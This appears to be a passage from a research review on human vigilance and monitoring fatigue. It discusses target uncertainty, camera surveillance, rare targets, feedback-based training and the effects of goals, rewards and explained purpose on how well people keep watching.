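Most of the evidence here concerns detection. People perform worse when targets appear in unpredictable places, and they concentrate on the parts of a display where targets are most likely. They also respond faster and more accurately when targets come at regular intervals.

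In experiments published in 1966 and 1971, Alluisi and colleagues measured how uncertain people were about when a signal would appear. They used bits, the unit of information theory, where each doubling of the number of equally likely moments adds one bit. Response times rose linearly with this uncertainty, so going from 8 equally likely moments to 16 would slow people by about as much as going from 16 to 32.

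The timing of harmless events also affects performance. If an event comes exactly every 12 seconds, people can rest in between without missing anything. In 1987 Scerbo and colleagues made the intervals irregular, which removed these breaks, and people performed worse. The National Academies describe only this effect on performance, though losing the breaks could also tire people.

The perfectly reliable cues in the air traffic experiment may have helped people for the same reason, by giving them safe moments to rest.

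Uncertain location, irregular timing and fast events do more harm in successive tasks than in simultaneous ones. Real jobs often combine these difficulties, so experiments that add only one of them to an otherwise easy task may understate their effect.

### Many possible targets

An operator watching for one target can dismiss everything that does not match it. With twenty possible targets, the operator may have to check each event against several descriptions, which should take more work. But if operators tire because they have too little to do, a longer list could keep them more engaged.

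Most of the relevant experiments added places to watch rather than kinds of target, and their results conflict. In 1963, Jerison asked people to monitor three displays at once, and their performance declined from the first signal instead of after the usual five or ten minutes. Adams and colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources, any of which could produce a signal at any moment. Performance declined little or not at all, even over several hours, although people missed signals throughout.

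Greater mental demand also prevented the decrement in experiments by Warm and colleagues in 1984. But Loeb and colleagues reported three years later that this worked only up to a fairly low level of demand. Beyond that, performance got worse and the decrement returned.

People watching security cameras show a similar limit. *Looking for trouble* (Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler, 2013) describes a 1973 experiment by Tickner and Poulton in which people watched prison cameras for suspicious events. They detected 83% of the events with four monitors, 84% with nine and 64% with sixteen. In a 2017 experiment by Stainer's group, the amount of visual information mattered more than the number of scenes. People detected less when there was more to see, whether in one scene or spread over several.

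Camera operators find large numbers of screens hard to manage. In interviews that Wallace and Diffley reported in 1998, half of the operators said they were comfortable monitoring up to four screens. Keval and Sasse later observed and interviewed staff in 13 control rooms, where operators said they felt overwhelmed by the amount of information. These reports indicate workload more directly than a count of missed incidents does. But they concern the number of screens, and an operator watching fifty might feel overwhelmed even when looking for one well-described person.

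### Undefined targets in camera surveillance

Camera operators also often have to look for something that nobody has defined. *See no evil*, a review by Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues of the mental demands of surveillance, distinguishes reactive from proactive work. In reactive surveillance, operators have a description, perhaps of a shoplifter who has just left a shop, and try to find the person who matches it. In proactive surveillance, they look for trouble that may not have started and may never start. Some workplaces, such as airports, give specific guidance on suspicious items and behaviour. Elsewhere, managers tell operators only to "do surveillance" or "look out for incidents".

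More detailed instructions can only partly solve this problem, because suspicious behaviour rarely has a single defining feature. Looking around is normal in a large shopping centre but may seem strange at an airport screening desk, where people usually face forwards in a line. Even there, it may mean nothing unless the person is also staring at the cameras, trying to hide something or looking nervous. Operators have to judge several weak signs together, taking the setting into account, and some threats will not be covered by any instructions.

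An unclear target could add mental work. Operators can't dismiss a scene just because one feature is missing. They may have to keep several possibilities in mind, such as pickpocketing, loitering and an argument that is turning violent. After noticing something, they also have to decide what it means and how seriously to take it. Hodgetts and colleagues cite experiments in which people searched less efficiently when they had less detailed information about the target, but these don't show whether operators would be more tired at the end of a shift.

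Vague instructions might even reduce the work, because operators can respond by narrowing the task. In the studies that Hodgetts and colleagues review, operators rely on recent experience, a "sixth sense" or prejudice, and often single out young men, particularly those in hooded sweatshirts or baseball caps. Watching a few people takes less effort than considering everyone on the screen, but it is unfair to those people and can lead the operator to miss something more serious elsewhere.

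Stainer and colleagues found a more defensible kind of narrowing when they tracked the eye movements of two police camera operators in Dundee. The operators had a wall of 47 monitors but spent more than 90% of their time looking at a single monitor on which they could call up any camera. They watched nightclubs closely at night and seldom looked at them in mid-morning. The recordings cover only six 15-minute sessions, and nobody knows how many incidents the operators missed. Still, the recordings show that people with an undefined target don't necessarily try to look for everything. They may watch for less than their employer intends, and this may be no more tiring than watching for a clear target.

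Undefined targets are also awkward to study, because researchers can't count hits and false alarms until they decide which events are targets. If they don't tell participants what they decided, they may count a reasonable suspicion as a false alarm. A low score could then mean that the participant was inattentive, or that the participant and the researchers disagreed about what was suspicious.

The most relevant experiment appears to be in *Signal complexity, response complexity, and signal specification in vigilance* (Childs, 1974), a Texas Tech University dissertation that led to a 1976 article. Childs varied how specifically he described the signal to watchers. The university's catalogue entry gives neither an abstract nor results. Because the findings haven't been checked, the experiment can't be used as evidence for or against the claim that unclear targets make watching more tiring.

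Researchers could also test this in control rooms, where operators do both reactive surveillance, such as following a suspect from camera to camera, and proactive surveillance, such as waiting for trouble. Operators could rate their fatigue before and after an hour of each. The comparison would be imperfect because following a suspect gives operators more to do, but researchers could reduce that difference by having them look for a described person who never appears.

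### Rare targets

Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues studied the effect of rarity with a task whose target was easy to describe. Dots moved along visible tracks towards an object in the centre of a screen, and each track turned at a right angle before it reached the object. Participants had to press a button if a dot of the relevant colour missed the turn and continued towards the object.

Half of the relevant dots missed the turn in one version of the task, and 6% did in the other. Each 110-second block of trials contained 16 targets in the first version and two in the second. People spent about 30 minutes on each version.

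During the first block, people missed 29% of the frequent targets and 40% of the rare ones. The miss rate for frequent targets then fell to about 17%, while the rate for rare targets rose to as much as 76% by the final block. The 76% figure is rough because each person had only two targets in that block, but there was evidence of a difference between the versions from the fourth block onwards. Correct responses also became slower with rare targets and faster with frequent ones.

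Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues recorded brain activity during the task with magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields that active neurons produce. They used a computer to estimate from these recordings how far each dot was from the central object. Over time, the recordings carried less information about distance when targets were rare and more when they were frequent. But this pattern appeared at only one of 15 distances, and the researchers caution against reading much into it. They could also predict errors from the recordings more than a second before people made them, which is more useful for safety.

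These results concern misses, response times and brain signals, so they don't show that rare targets made people more tired. The two versions also differed in more than rarity. People had eight times as many targets to respond to in the frequent version, so they had more to do and more reminders of their goal. In the rare version, they may also have become more cautious as they learned how seldom targets came. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) warn in *Beyond detection rate* that the demands of responding can distort measures of sensitivity and caution.

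Detection can fall over time even when targets are much more common than 6%. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched a stream of grey images and had to respond to any that stayed on the screen for 1.2 seconds instead of 0.8. Targets made up 10%, 15% or 20% of the images, and people detected fewer of them as time went on. They also had to compare each image's duration with one they remembered, so the rarity of targets was not the only difficulty.

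### From difficult targets to undefined ones

The strongest evidence that unclear targets raise workload comes from studies of faint targets. There is some evidence that comparing targets with memory causes more fatigue, though only alongside heavy data entry. Experiments in which targets appeared at uncertain places or times, or came from many sources, mostly measured detection, so we can only infer that these conditions are more tiring. The same is true of undefined targets, the problem that training in what to watch for is supposed to fix.

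Watching would still be tiring even if the target were perfectly clear. In 1989 Johnson and McMenemy had US soldiers stand in a foxhole position for three hours of simulated sentry duty and watch for pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops. The soldiers responded more slowly as the watch went on, and their mood shifted from vigour to fatigue. They already knew what an enemy silhouette looked like, though clearer targets might have reduced their fatigue.

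The findings about faint targets plausibly extend to undefined ones. Faint targets are demanding because they look much like harmless events, and undefined targets can look that way to an observer who doesn't know the signs. Someone who has never learned how a street fight begins may be unable to tell a group that is about to start one from any other group. Teaching that person the signs could separate the two bell curves, much as brightening a signal does, and so make each judgement easier.

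The analogy fails if the untrained operator was ignoring most of the screen instead of making those judgements. After training, that operator might catch more incidents but finish the shift more tired.

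## Does training on the targets help in controlled experiments?

Most experiments gave feedback to people who already knew what the target was, which is slightly different from testing whether target training relieves watchers or just gives them more to do. Practice with feedback seems to make people better at telling targets from non-targets. There is much less evidence that it stops their performance from declining during a watch, and little that it makes watching less tiring.

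### How target training could work

People searching for something compare what they see with a picture or description held in mind, which psychologists call a template. A guard told to watch for "trouble" has a template that fits almost any group of teenagers. Studying recordings of how fights begin narrows the template, so fewer harmless scenes look like targets and d' rises. This should help from the first minute of a watch, but there is no particular reason to expect a smaller decline later on unless easier judgements also use up less attention.

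Training might also make it easier to compare what is seen with a remembered standard. A bank clerk who has handled thousands of notes may notice that one is slightly too small without measuring it against another, while a new clerk has to keep the normal size in mind or find a second note. This should help most in successive tasks, where the watcher has to remember the standard. Sensitivity tends to fall most in those tasks, so training might also reduce the decline.

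Watchers also learn how rare targets are. Szalma (1997), in *Intraclass and Interclass Transfer in Training for Vigilance*, thinks this is probably why they grow more cautious about reporting targets during a watch. Trainees who had practised with a realistic number of targets would already be cautious at the start, so their hit rate would stay steadier, but partly because it would start lower. A steady hit rate is little benefit if it is no higher than the rate other people fall to after half an hour.

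In 1981, Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider brought to vigilance research the idea that practice might make detection automatic. People who always look for the same targets, and never have to treat those targets as harmless, may eventually notice them without effort, much as most of us notice our own name in a conversation across the room. If a target in one session is a harmless event in the next, detection should still take effort even after practice.

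Automatic detection would be the best possible result of target training, because detecting targets without effort would not deplete the operator's attention. It would be hard to achieve in many jobs because the targets change. A white van that is on a guard's list of wanted vehicles on Monday may be an ordinary delivery van on Tuesday. Fisk and Schneider's results have not been checked, so they can't count here as evidence that the idea works.

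### Practice with feedback

Researchers have mostly trained people for vigilance tasks by giving them feedback on their performance. Szalma lists experiments from 1959 onwards in which feedback made people faster or more accurate at these tasks. He adds that feedback has helped less reliably in other kinds of learning.

Feedback can improve performance while people are receiving it without training them. For example, a voice that announces a miss may simply make them more alert. Feedback counts as training only if people still do better after it stops. This distinction matters in real jobs, because a system that could tell operators they had just missed a fault could have reported the fault in the first place.

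Some of the improvement from practising with feedback seems to last after the feedback stops. Earl Wiener found this in 1963, and again in 1968 with repeated practice sessions. In 1967 he argued that the benefit was mostly general, so training on one vigilance task would help people with another, whatever the two tasks required.

If Wiener was right, training watchers would be cheap, because an employer could have shuttle operators practise on any convenient display instead of collecting examples of real faults. But this would weaken the case for target training, because a benefit that is the same whatever targets people practise on can't come from knowing the targets. It would have to come from something like better concentration, more effort, or getting used to long periods of watching.

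### Does the benefit carry over to other tasks?

Becker, Warm and Dember tested Wiener's claim in 1994, in an experiment that Szalma describes. People judged the lengths of lines in two versions of a task. In the simultaneous version, they decided whether one line in a pair was longer than the other. In the successive version, they decided whether a line was longer than normal. They practised one version with feedback and then did either the same version or the other one.

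Practice helped a good deal when people were tested on the same version of the task. People who had practised comparing lines on the screen gained nothing when they had to compare a line with memory. People who had practised comparing a line with memory gained some benefit when they switched to comparing lines on the screen, but much less than from practice on the same version. Becker and colleagues concluded that people learn skills that suit a particular type of task.

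However, the people who benefited most had practised on exactly the display they were later tested on, so the experiment could not show whether they had learned how to make comparisons on a screen or had just become familiar with those particular lines. Szalma tried to separate these explanations in his thesis at the University of Cincinnati, which he wrote under Joel Warm.

Szalma gave 96 students a simultaneous task in which they imagined flying a Navy jet and watched a simulated artificial horizon, the cockpit instrument that shows whether a plane is level. A green ring flashed up with a short horizontal line on either side. Normally the lines were level with each other, and the target was a flash in which they were 2 millimetres out of line.

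Other students practised with a large green disk that stood for their plane and a smaller dot on each side that stood for a wingman. They had to notice when one dot was half a centimetre further out than the other. This was also a simultaneous task, but it looked nothing like the horizon. Others saw only one wingman and had to notice when the dot was 3 millimetres further away than usual. That made the task successive, though the display was almost the same.

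In all three tasks, each image stayed on screen for a fifth of a second, about 30 images appeared per minute, and 3.6% of them were targets. The practice session lasted 24 minutes. Half of the students in each task heard a recorded voice say "correct", "miss" or "false alarm". The other half heard "save" whenever they responded, which told them only that the computer had registered the key press. After a 15-minute break, all the students did the horizon task for 32 minutes without feedback.

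During practice, students who received feedback were better at telling targets from non-targets (measured by d') in all three tasks. Szalma gives no effect sizes, but his test statistics imply that feedback accounted for about 13% of the relevant variation in d', a moderate effect.

On the later test, students who had practised with two wingmen did as well as those who had practised on the horizon itself, even though their practice had been harder (an average d' of 2.32, compared with 3.04 for the horizon). Both groups had higher sensitivity than students who had practised on the horizon without feedback. Students who had practised with one wingman scored in between, and the difference between them and the students without feedback was not statistically reliable.

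The students evidently learned more than what one display looked like. Szalma suggests that simultaneous tasks teach people to shift their attention between parts of a display, while successive tasks teach them to hold a standard in memory. Training for inspectors who compare parts with a remembered size should therefore include practice in remembering that size, even if an on-screen comparison would be easier to teach.

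The results are not decisive against Wiener, because with only 16 students in each group the experiment could easily have missed a small general benefit. Such a benefit would explain the in-between scores of the one-wingman group, and Becker and colleagues had also found a weak effect in that direction. Some of what people learn may be general, but Szalma's students gained more when they practised the kind of judgement they would later have to make.

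### A higher level with the same slope

Sensitivity fell in every group over the 32 minutes of the horizon test, and Szalma says the training did not eliminate this decline. The groups that had benefited from feedback had higher sensitivity throughout, but he found no reliable difference in how fast the groups declined.

Higher sensitivity throughout the test is still useful. But an employer who mistook it for protection against the decrement might give trained operators longer shifts, and could lose the benefit as their sensitivity continued to fall.

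The experiment had only 16 people in each group, so failing to find a difference in slope doesn't prove that the slopes were equal. Each eight-minute stage contained only about nine targets, so one extra miss lowered a student's hit rate for that stage by about 11 percentage points. A training course might slow the decline enough to matter in practice, but too little for this experiment to detect.

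Szalma writes that Dittmar, Warm and Dember did find, in a 1985 report, that telling people about their hits or their false alarms raised their sensitivity and eliminated the decline. But nobody had yet examined whether such effects on sensitivity lasted after feedback stopped. The 1985 result may therefore show that feedback sustains performance while it is given, which is compatible with Szalma's finding that performance declines after feedback stops.

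In Szalma's experiment, all six groups had already watched for 24 minutes before the test began. Sensitivity on the horizon task hardly changed during practice but fell during the test. The 15-minute break may have been too short for people to recover, in which case some of the decline came from the training session. Checking this would have required another group that learned the task briefly and took the test fresh.

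Some tasks produce no decline in performance for training to reduce. Diaz and Hancock (2025), in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance*, had students watch two-digit numbers for 30 minutes and respond when the digits were the same or differed by one, as in 44 or 56. A new number appeared every two seconds, and 6.6% were targets. As the session went on, the students became faster, detected more targets and made fewer false alarms. Diaz and Hancock suggest that the task was too easy. An experiment like this can show whether feedback improves performance, but not whether it reduces a decline over time.

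### Does feedback make people more cautious?

In Szalma's horizon and two-wingman tasks, students who received feedback became considerably more cautious and stayed more cautious in the later test. His test statistics imply that feedback accounted for about 38% of the relevant variation in c, the measure of caution, during practice, about three times its share of the variation in sensitivity. In the one-wingman task, feedback had no reliable effect on caution.

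When d' and c both rise, people do not necessarily detect more targets. The thesis gives no hit or false alarm rates, so this example uses invented figures to illustrate what could happen in an hour of watching at Szalma's rates, with 1,800 events, about 65 of them targets.

| | d' | c | Hits | False alarms | Missed targets per hour | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice without feedback | 2.8 | 0.2 | 88% | 5.5% | 7.5 | 95 |
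| Practice with feedback | 3.3 | 0.6 | 85% | 1.2% | 9.5 | 21 |

In this example, feedback makes the watcher much better at telling targets from non-targets, but the watcher misses two more targets every hour. Almost all of the improvement is in avoiding false alarms.

Whether the shift in c from 0.2 to 0.6 is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The best c is the natural logarithm of the best β, divided by d'. With about 27 non-targets for every target, and both kinds of error equally harmful, the best β is about 27. For a watcher with a d' of 3.3, the best c is then about 1.0, so the shift brings c closer to the best value. But if missing a target is fifty times as harmful as a false alarm, the best c is about −0.2, so the watcher was already too reluctant to report targets before training and became more so afterwards.

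Dittmar and colleagues found that feedback only about false alarms made people more cautious, while feedback only about hits or only about misses made them more willing to respond. Szalma gave all three kinds together and suspects that the false-alarm feedback had the strongest influence.

They might have because targets are so rare. A trainee with the hit and false alarm rates in the table's first row would hear "false alarm" about 38 times in a 24-minute session and "miss" only three times, so most of the criticism would be for responding too readily. An instructor who wants operators to report doubtful faults could therefore unintentionally train them not to.

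Feedback can also shift people's priorities between speed and accuracy. Diaz and Hancock summarise a systematic review which found that feedback on accuracy tends to make people more accurate but slower, while feedback on response time tends to make them faster but less accurate. An experiment that measured only speed or only accuracy could make this trade-off look like a general improvement.

### Training soldiers with a video game

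A soldier looking for roadside bombs has a harder job than Szalma's students, because the view keeps changing, there are several kinds of target, and many harmless objects look suspicious. Szalma and other researchers therefore built a vigilance task in a military video game. Participants travel a fixed route through a virtual landscape at a steady pace and look for signs of a bomb, such as fuel cans, command wires and pressure plates. They practise with or without feedback, then make a similar journey without feedback.

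Teo, Schmidt and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect Of Knowledge Of Results For Training Vigilance*, found that people who received feedback performed better, both during practice and on the later journey. Szalma, Daly and colleagues (2018), in *Training For Vigilance On The Move*, reported four experiments with students and soldiers. Among both students and soldiers, those who had practised with feedback outperformed those who had practised without it.

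These experiments suggest that feedback training works on more than flashing dots. The soldiers' results are especially useful because psychology students who take part for course credit may have little reason to try hard until someone points out their mistakes. Soldiers have a better reason to take bomb detection seriously, although they aren't in danger in a simulator.

The benefit also does not seem to depend much on personality. Teo, Schmidt and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects Of Individual Differences On Vigilance Training And Performance*, looked at traits including proneness to boredom, control of attention, extraversion and neuroticism. In general, these traits affected neither performance nor how much the training helped. If this holds up, employers would not need to select people for feedback training by personality.

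It is less clear whether the training slows a decline in performance in this setting, because the game does not always produce one. An earlier study funded by the US Army Research Institute used the same exercise and found no decrement during practice or on the journey afterwards. The training still improved performance, since people who had received feedback detected more targets and responded faster.

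Participants in that study still became less engaged and more distressed during the training, and reported more attempts to avoid thinking about the task.

The practice journeys also closely resembled the test journey, so the benefit might not carry over to a real road. The change from Szalma's two-wingman display to the horizon was larger in one sense, because the students had to find a target that looked quite different from the old one.

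### Does it make watching less tiring?

The same line of research offers the most direct evidence about strain. In *The Effects Of Feedback In Vigilance Training On Performance, Workload, Stress*, Teo, Schmidt and colleagues (2013) tested whether feedback could improve detection and also make the task less demanding and stressful. People who received feedback again did better, even after the feedback stopped, but their ratings of workload and stress were not substantially different.

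The trained people detected more without finding the task noticeably harder, which suggests that training need not wear operators out. But the result is disappointing for anyone who hopes that training will relieve monitoring fatigue. If knowing the targets better had made each judgement much easier, people should have rated the workload as lower.

One possible explanation is that two effects cancelled out. Trainees might have found each judgement easier but also looked more carefully, because they now knew how much they had been missing. The questionnaires would then show no change even though the training had affected both difficulty and effort.

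Becker and colleagues (1995) also examined feedback and workload, with jet engine noise in the background. *Training For Vigilance* (Szalma, Hancock and colleagues, 2005) examined how the format of feedback affects performance and stress, and whether optimists and pessimists differ. The workload and stress findings of these two studies have not been checked, so the 2013 result from Teo and colleagues should not be treated as settled. Szalma's 1997 experiment does not help because it reports results only for sensitivity and caution, although its consent form mentions a workload questionnaire.

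Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, report that people who play action video games rate the overall workload of a vigilance task lower than non-players do, and perform better at it. Years of watching for fast, unpredictable targets might make monitoring easier. But the players chose their hobby, and people who already find it easy to concentrate on a screen may be more likely to take up such games.

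Training could also add to fatigue, since practice is itself a vigilance task. An operator who practises for half an hour before a shift may start it already tired. In *Examining Energetic and Structural Components of Knowledge of Result*, a doctoral dissertation that Szalma supervised at the University of Central Florida, Fraulini (2017) set out to learn how practice and feedback each help people stay vigilant, and to develop training that would not reduce trainees' cognitive resources. He then used this training to study transfer to other tasks.

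The dissertation's findings have not been checked, but its aim suggests that training may itself tire people, an effect most training experiments are not designed to detect. They compare people who practised with feedback to people who practised for just as long without it, so any tiredness from the practice affects both groups and does not show up in the difference between them. An employer, however, is choosing between training people and leaving them fresh.

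Shorter practice might reduce this burden. Fraulini, Perez and colleagues (2017), in *A Preliminary Study Examining Novel Training Paradigms For Vigilance*, report that practice improved performance on a later watch and made the training more efficient. More efficient training may still be tiring, though, and researchers would have to ask trainees how they felt to find out.

### How much of the benefit comes from knowing the targets?

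When trainees hear the feedback "miss", they learn that the image they have just seen was a target, which helps them to learn what targets look like. They also learn that they are doing badly, which may make them try harder, and the sound breaks the monotony. Al-Shargie and colleagues similarly note in their review that full feedback on hits and false alarms gives people information about the signals but can also motivate them.

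In Szalma's experiment, students with feedback heard a comment on each of the roughly 26 targets in the practice session, whether or not they responded. Students without feedback heard "save" only when they pressed the key, so they heard nothing when they missed a target. The feedback group therefore got more instruction about the targets, more reasons to try harder and more interruptions, and comparing the two groups can't separate the effects of these differences.

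Evidence suggests that knowledge isn't the whole explanation. Diaz and Hancock cite a 1963 experiment by Loeb and Schmidt in which false feedback, unrelated to how people had performed, still helped to keep their responses from slowing down. People can't learn what a target looks like from such feedback, so the benefit must have come from motivation or from the interruption.

But motivation doesn't explain Szalma's results very well. Students who practised with one wingman heard the same voice, for the same length of time, as those who practised with two. If the voice had only made them more motivated, both groups should have done equally well on the horizon test. Only the two-wingman group clearly benefited, which suggests that those students had learned something about how to make the comparison.

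Diaz and Hancock tried to separate information from motivation directly. One group in their number task saw the words "Hit", "Miss" or "False Alarm", along with their response time in milliseconds. Another saw a happy face after a hit and an angry one after a miss or false alarm. The other three groups saw a neutral face, the word "Saved", or no feedback. After exclusions, 119 students remained, or about 24 in each group.

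Students who received the detailed information responded faster than those who received nothing. The kind of feedback made no reliable difference to hits, false alarms, sensitivity or caution. It also made no difference to the interest, effort or tension the students reported. Diaz and Hancock conclude that feedback works because of the quality of the information, and that motivation is probably secondary.

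That conclusion goes further than their results. They included the "Saved" group to check whether any text on the screen would have the same effect, and the informed group was not reliably faster than the "Saved" group. The informed students may also have treated their response times as scores to beat. And the faces may have been weak motivators, since the students who saw them reported no more interest or effort than the others.

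The lack of any effect on accuracy may be more informative. Before the task, everyone took a short quiz on the rule for what counted as a target, and Diaz and Hancock excluded anyone who got a question wrong. All the students in the analysis therefore knew what to look for. If feedback improves accuracy by teaching people the targets, it should do little for people who already know them, and that is what happened. This is only weak evidence, because the task may also have been too easy for anything to improve accuracy much.

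Szalma's students had more to learn. They too could state the rule that two lines should be level, because the instructions explained it and showed them normal images and targets before they started. But they also had to be able to see a 2-millimetre gap in a fifth of a second, and feedback could help them learn to do that.

In the feedback experiments, people who already knew what a target was got better at recognising it. An operator who has been watching for "anything unusual" doesn't have that knowledge, and might gain much more from a few good examples than Szalma's students gained from 24 minutes of feedback. The experiments didn't test this, because the students in every group had seen the examples before their performance was measured.

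## Does knowing why the watch matters help?

Purpose-focused training teaches people why the watch matters as well as what to look for. A hospital technician who monitors patients' heart traces may know what a dangerous rhythm looks like but not what happens after reporting one. The technician could learn that nurses act on each report and that a few minutes can decide whether a patient lives. This gives the technician a reason to keep watching, but it doesn't make a dangerous rhythm easier to recognise.

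Instructors often teach why the watch matters and what to watch for at the same time. If they tell technicians that a patient died after a short run of fast, wide beats that nobody reported, they give a reason to watch and also describe a target. If the technicians then did better, we couldn't tell which part had helped.

Researchers do not seem to have tested whether telling people why the watch matters helps by itself. They have tested goals, rewards and choices, which might work in some of the same ways. These often improve performance and sometimes slow its decline, but there is little evidence that they make watching less tiring.

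### How a reason might work

Knowing why the watch matters could make people more willing to make an effort. On the opportunity-cost account of fatigue, knowing that a missed fault could kill someone raises the value of continuing to monitor. People should then perform better, but they might also finish more tired because they worked harder.

Knowing why the watch matters could also help operators keep the goal in mind. A technician whose thoughts have drifted to dinner might remember the patients and look back at the screen. If so, we would expect fewer off-task thoughts and steadier performance late in the watch.

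Knowing why the watch matters might make it less boring. A technician may find a heart trace more interesting if they know it belongs to someone recovering from surgery. If fatigue comes partly from losing interest, operators who know the reason should feel less tired. But they would still have no more to do, which limits how much knowing it could help.

Knowing why the watch matters might also just change what people are willing to report. Suppose a watcher with a d' of 2.5 learns how harmful a miss is, and c falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Hits rise from 67% to 80%, and false alarms rise from 2% to 5%. That may be a good trade for the hospital, but the watcher is no better at telling targets from non-targets.

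### Specific goals

In 2021, Robison, Unsworth and Brewer published four experiments on goals, feedback and rewards. Participants watched a row of zeros on a screen and pressed the spacebar as soon as the zeros began to count up. They did this repeatedly for about half an hour.

In the first experiment, Robison split 105 students into three groups. He told one group to keep their average response time below 300 milliseconds, which only about one person in ten had managed in earlier work, and another to keep it below 800 milliseconds, which is very easy. He told the rest to respond as quickly as possible. Between the first and last blocks of the task, average responses slowed by 43 milliseconds with the hard goal, 62 with the easy one and 73 with no specific goal.

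Everyone slowed down, but people with a hard goal slowed somewhat less. This benefit is not very dependable. Strayer, Robison and Unsworth (2023), in *Effects of goal-setting on sustained attention and attention lapses*, note that the fourth of the 2021 experiments, which used a range of goals, did not reproduce the reduction in very slow responses.

One problem is that many students never adopted the goal. When Robison asked them afterwards what their goal had been, only 9 of the 35 with the hard goal mentioned 300 milliseconds. In the second experiment, some students also saw their average time after each block and a message about whether they were on pace. Of those with both the goal and this feedback, 47% mentioned the goal, compared with 6% of those with the goal but no feedback. Explaining the reason for a watch once, on an operator's first day, may have as little effect on the operator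 as the goal had on most of these students.

Feedback also increased people's motivation and reduced their off-task thoughts, whether or not they had a goal. But their responses still slowed over the half hour.

Strayer and her colleagues then tried goals that became harder during the task. A cross appeared in one of four boxes, and students pressed the matching key. In an online experiment with 100 students, half had to respond within 450 milliseconds for the first third of the task, 400 for the second and 350 for the last. The others were told to respond as quickly and accurately as possible, and saw a reminder before each new block.

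The students with vague instructions slowed down over about 25 minutes, while those with progressively harder goals kept a steady speed. The same thing happened when 81 students did the task in a laboratory with slightly harder goals. Neither group with progressively harder goals became faster as the limits tightened, so the goals seem to have prevented a decline without improving performance.

These are the clearest results in which changing the instructions removed a decline. But they don't fit the idea that goals work by keeping the mind on the task, because off-task thoughts became more common at the same rate in both groups. Strayer and colleagues did not ask anyone how tired they felt.

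The results also may not apply to someone who watches for rare faults, for two reasons. First, the cross appeared every few seconds, so the experiments measured how fast people responded to frequent targets, not whether they noticed rare ones. Second, the students could judge whether they were slow by comparing the time limit with their response time, which they saw after each correct answer. An operator who knows that passengers might fall if a shuttle brakes suddenly has no such standard during an hour in which nothing happens.

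### Payment and time off

A reward gives people a personal reason to do well, but they don't learn from it why anyone else needs the watch. In the third of the 2021 experiments, all the students had the 300-millisecond goal and feedback on their progress. Some would earn $10 if they met the goal, and others could leave half an hour early.

Neither reward made people faster than those who had the same goal but no reward. Students offered the chance to leave early reported feeling more motivated and alert throughout, but they performed no better. The cash did not improve alertness or motivation.

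The goal was probably too hard for the rewards to matter. Each group averaged between 360 and 367 milliseconds, and the students could see after every block how far they were from the limit. Students who could tell that the $10 was out of reach had little reason to keep trying for it.

A reward that increases with performance may work better. Garner, Shuman and Robison (2024), in *Piece-Rate Time-Based Incentives Improve Sustained Attention*, told some participants that the length of the session would depend partly on how well they did. Responses slowed in both groups, but less among those who could shorten the session.

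*Not all benefits are equal* reports that people had fewer lapses of attention when they could avoid a penalty, much as when they could earn a reward. Combining the two worked better than the penalty alone. The proposed explanation is that a goal stays more active in working memory when more depends on it. That would fit the idea that a reason helps people remember what they are doing, but people who simply tried harder would also have fewer lapses.

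If people earn a little for each good response, they have less left to earn as a long watch nears its end, so their incentive to keep trying may weaken just when they are most tired. The danger to a patient, by contrast, is as great in the last minute of a shift as in the first. A good explanation of that danger might therefore motivate people for longer than a bonus would, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

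### Choosing the task

Peter Hancock argues that watching wears people down because someone else imposes it, so another approach is to let them choose. In *Performance, Workload, And Stress In Vigilance*, Szalma and Hancock (2006) offered people a choice between an easy and a hard version of a vigilance task, which differed in how fast events came. The choice was an illusion, because the researchers then decided at random whose preference to follow. A comparison group was given no choice.

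People who chose a version and got it detected more targets, but did not rate the work as less demanding or stressful. Believing that they had chosen the task seems to have improved their performance without making the work more pleasant, which fits poorly with the idea that watching is unpleasant because it is forced. We also can't tell from an overall increase in detections whether performance declined more slowly.

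Isard and Szalma (2015) followed this up in *The Effect Of Perceived Choice On Performance, Workload, And Stress*. They found marginal reductions in false alarms and frustration, depending on the choice condition, and performance over time followed the pattern of earlier research. A marginal drop in frustration isn't enough to show that choice makes monitoring less tiring.

Choosing a task is also different from knowing its purpose. A guard might choose the quieter of two screens without knowing why either needs watching, and a conscript might understand why sentry duty matters but resent having to do it.

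### Do motivated people end up more tired?

If people perform better only because they try harder, motivation might improve safety but increase fatigue. Extra effort is quite a plausible explanation for the better performance. Strayer and Unsworth (2025), in *Investigating the role of attentional effort in the efficacy of goal-setting*, repeated the task with the four boxes while recording the pupils of 80 students. Pupils widen when people put in mental effort, and they widened more in students with progressively harder goals, both as they prepared for the cross and as they responded to it.

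These students also had fewer lapses and, unlike in the earlier experiments, fewer off-task thoughts. It isn't clear why the goals affected their thoughts this time. The pupil measurements suggest that a specific goal makes people work harder, not that it makes the work easier.

The evidence that this extra effort tires people is weaker. Participants in all four of the 2021 experiments reported more fatigue over time, according to *UTA study* (2021), a news release from Robison's university, UT Arlington. But people with a hard goal did not feel less alert than the others. In the first experiment, alertness fell at about the same rate with or without a goal, and in the second it fell slightly less among people who had one.

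Robison also made a more direct comparison in the second experiment, between students who said afterwards that they had been pursuing the 300-millisecond goal and others who had been given it but had apparently let it go. Both groups reported similar alertness, and it fell at a similar rate, although those pursuing the goal should have felt worse if striving for a hard goal is exhausting. However, fewer than twenty students had kept the goal, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference. Those who kept it may also have been people who tire less easily.

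Over half an hour, motivating people doesn't seem to make them noticeably more tired or give them much relief. It might tire them more over a working shift. Extra effort may be part of what tired the people in Warm's experiment with 12-hour days, and an operator with a strong sense of duty could keep up that effort for months. Half-hour experiments with students can't rule out this longer-term fatigue.

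### A test of the reason itself

There appears to be no published experiment in which one group was told why the watch mattered, another was not, and both had the same knowledge of the targets. Mackworth's experiment with an imaginary aircraft had a similar design, but the danger was only pretend. In 1977 Nachreiner reported an experiment meant to make a laboratory watch matter to its participants. Its findings are unchecked, so they can't count as evidence either way.

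A fair test would compare people who hear why the watch matters with people who hear an equally forceful request to pay attention, without the explanation. Both groups should show beforehand that they can recognise the targets equally well. The comparison group needs the request because urging people to try hard can itself reduce lapses. Strayer and colleagues cite two studies in which it did, and Mackworth's telephone message had a similar effect without explaining why the clock mattered. Someone who hears a serious talk about patient safety may respond mainly to the implied request to pay attention.

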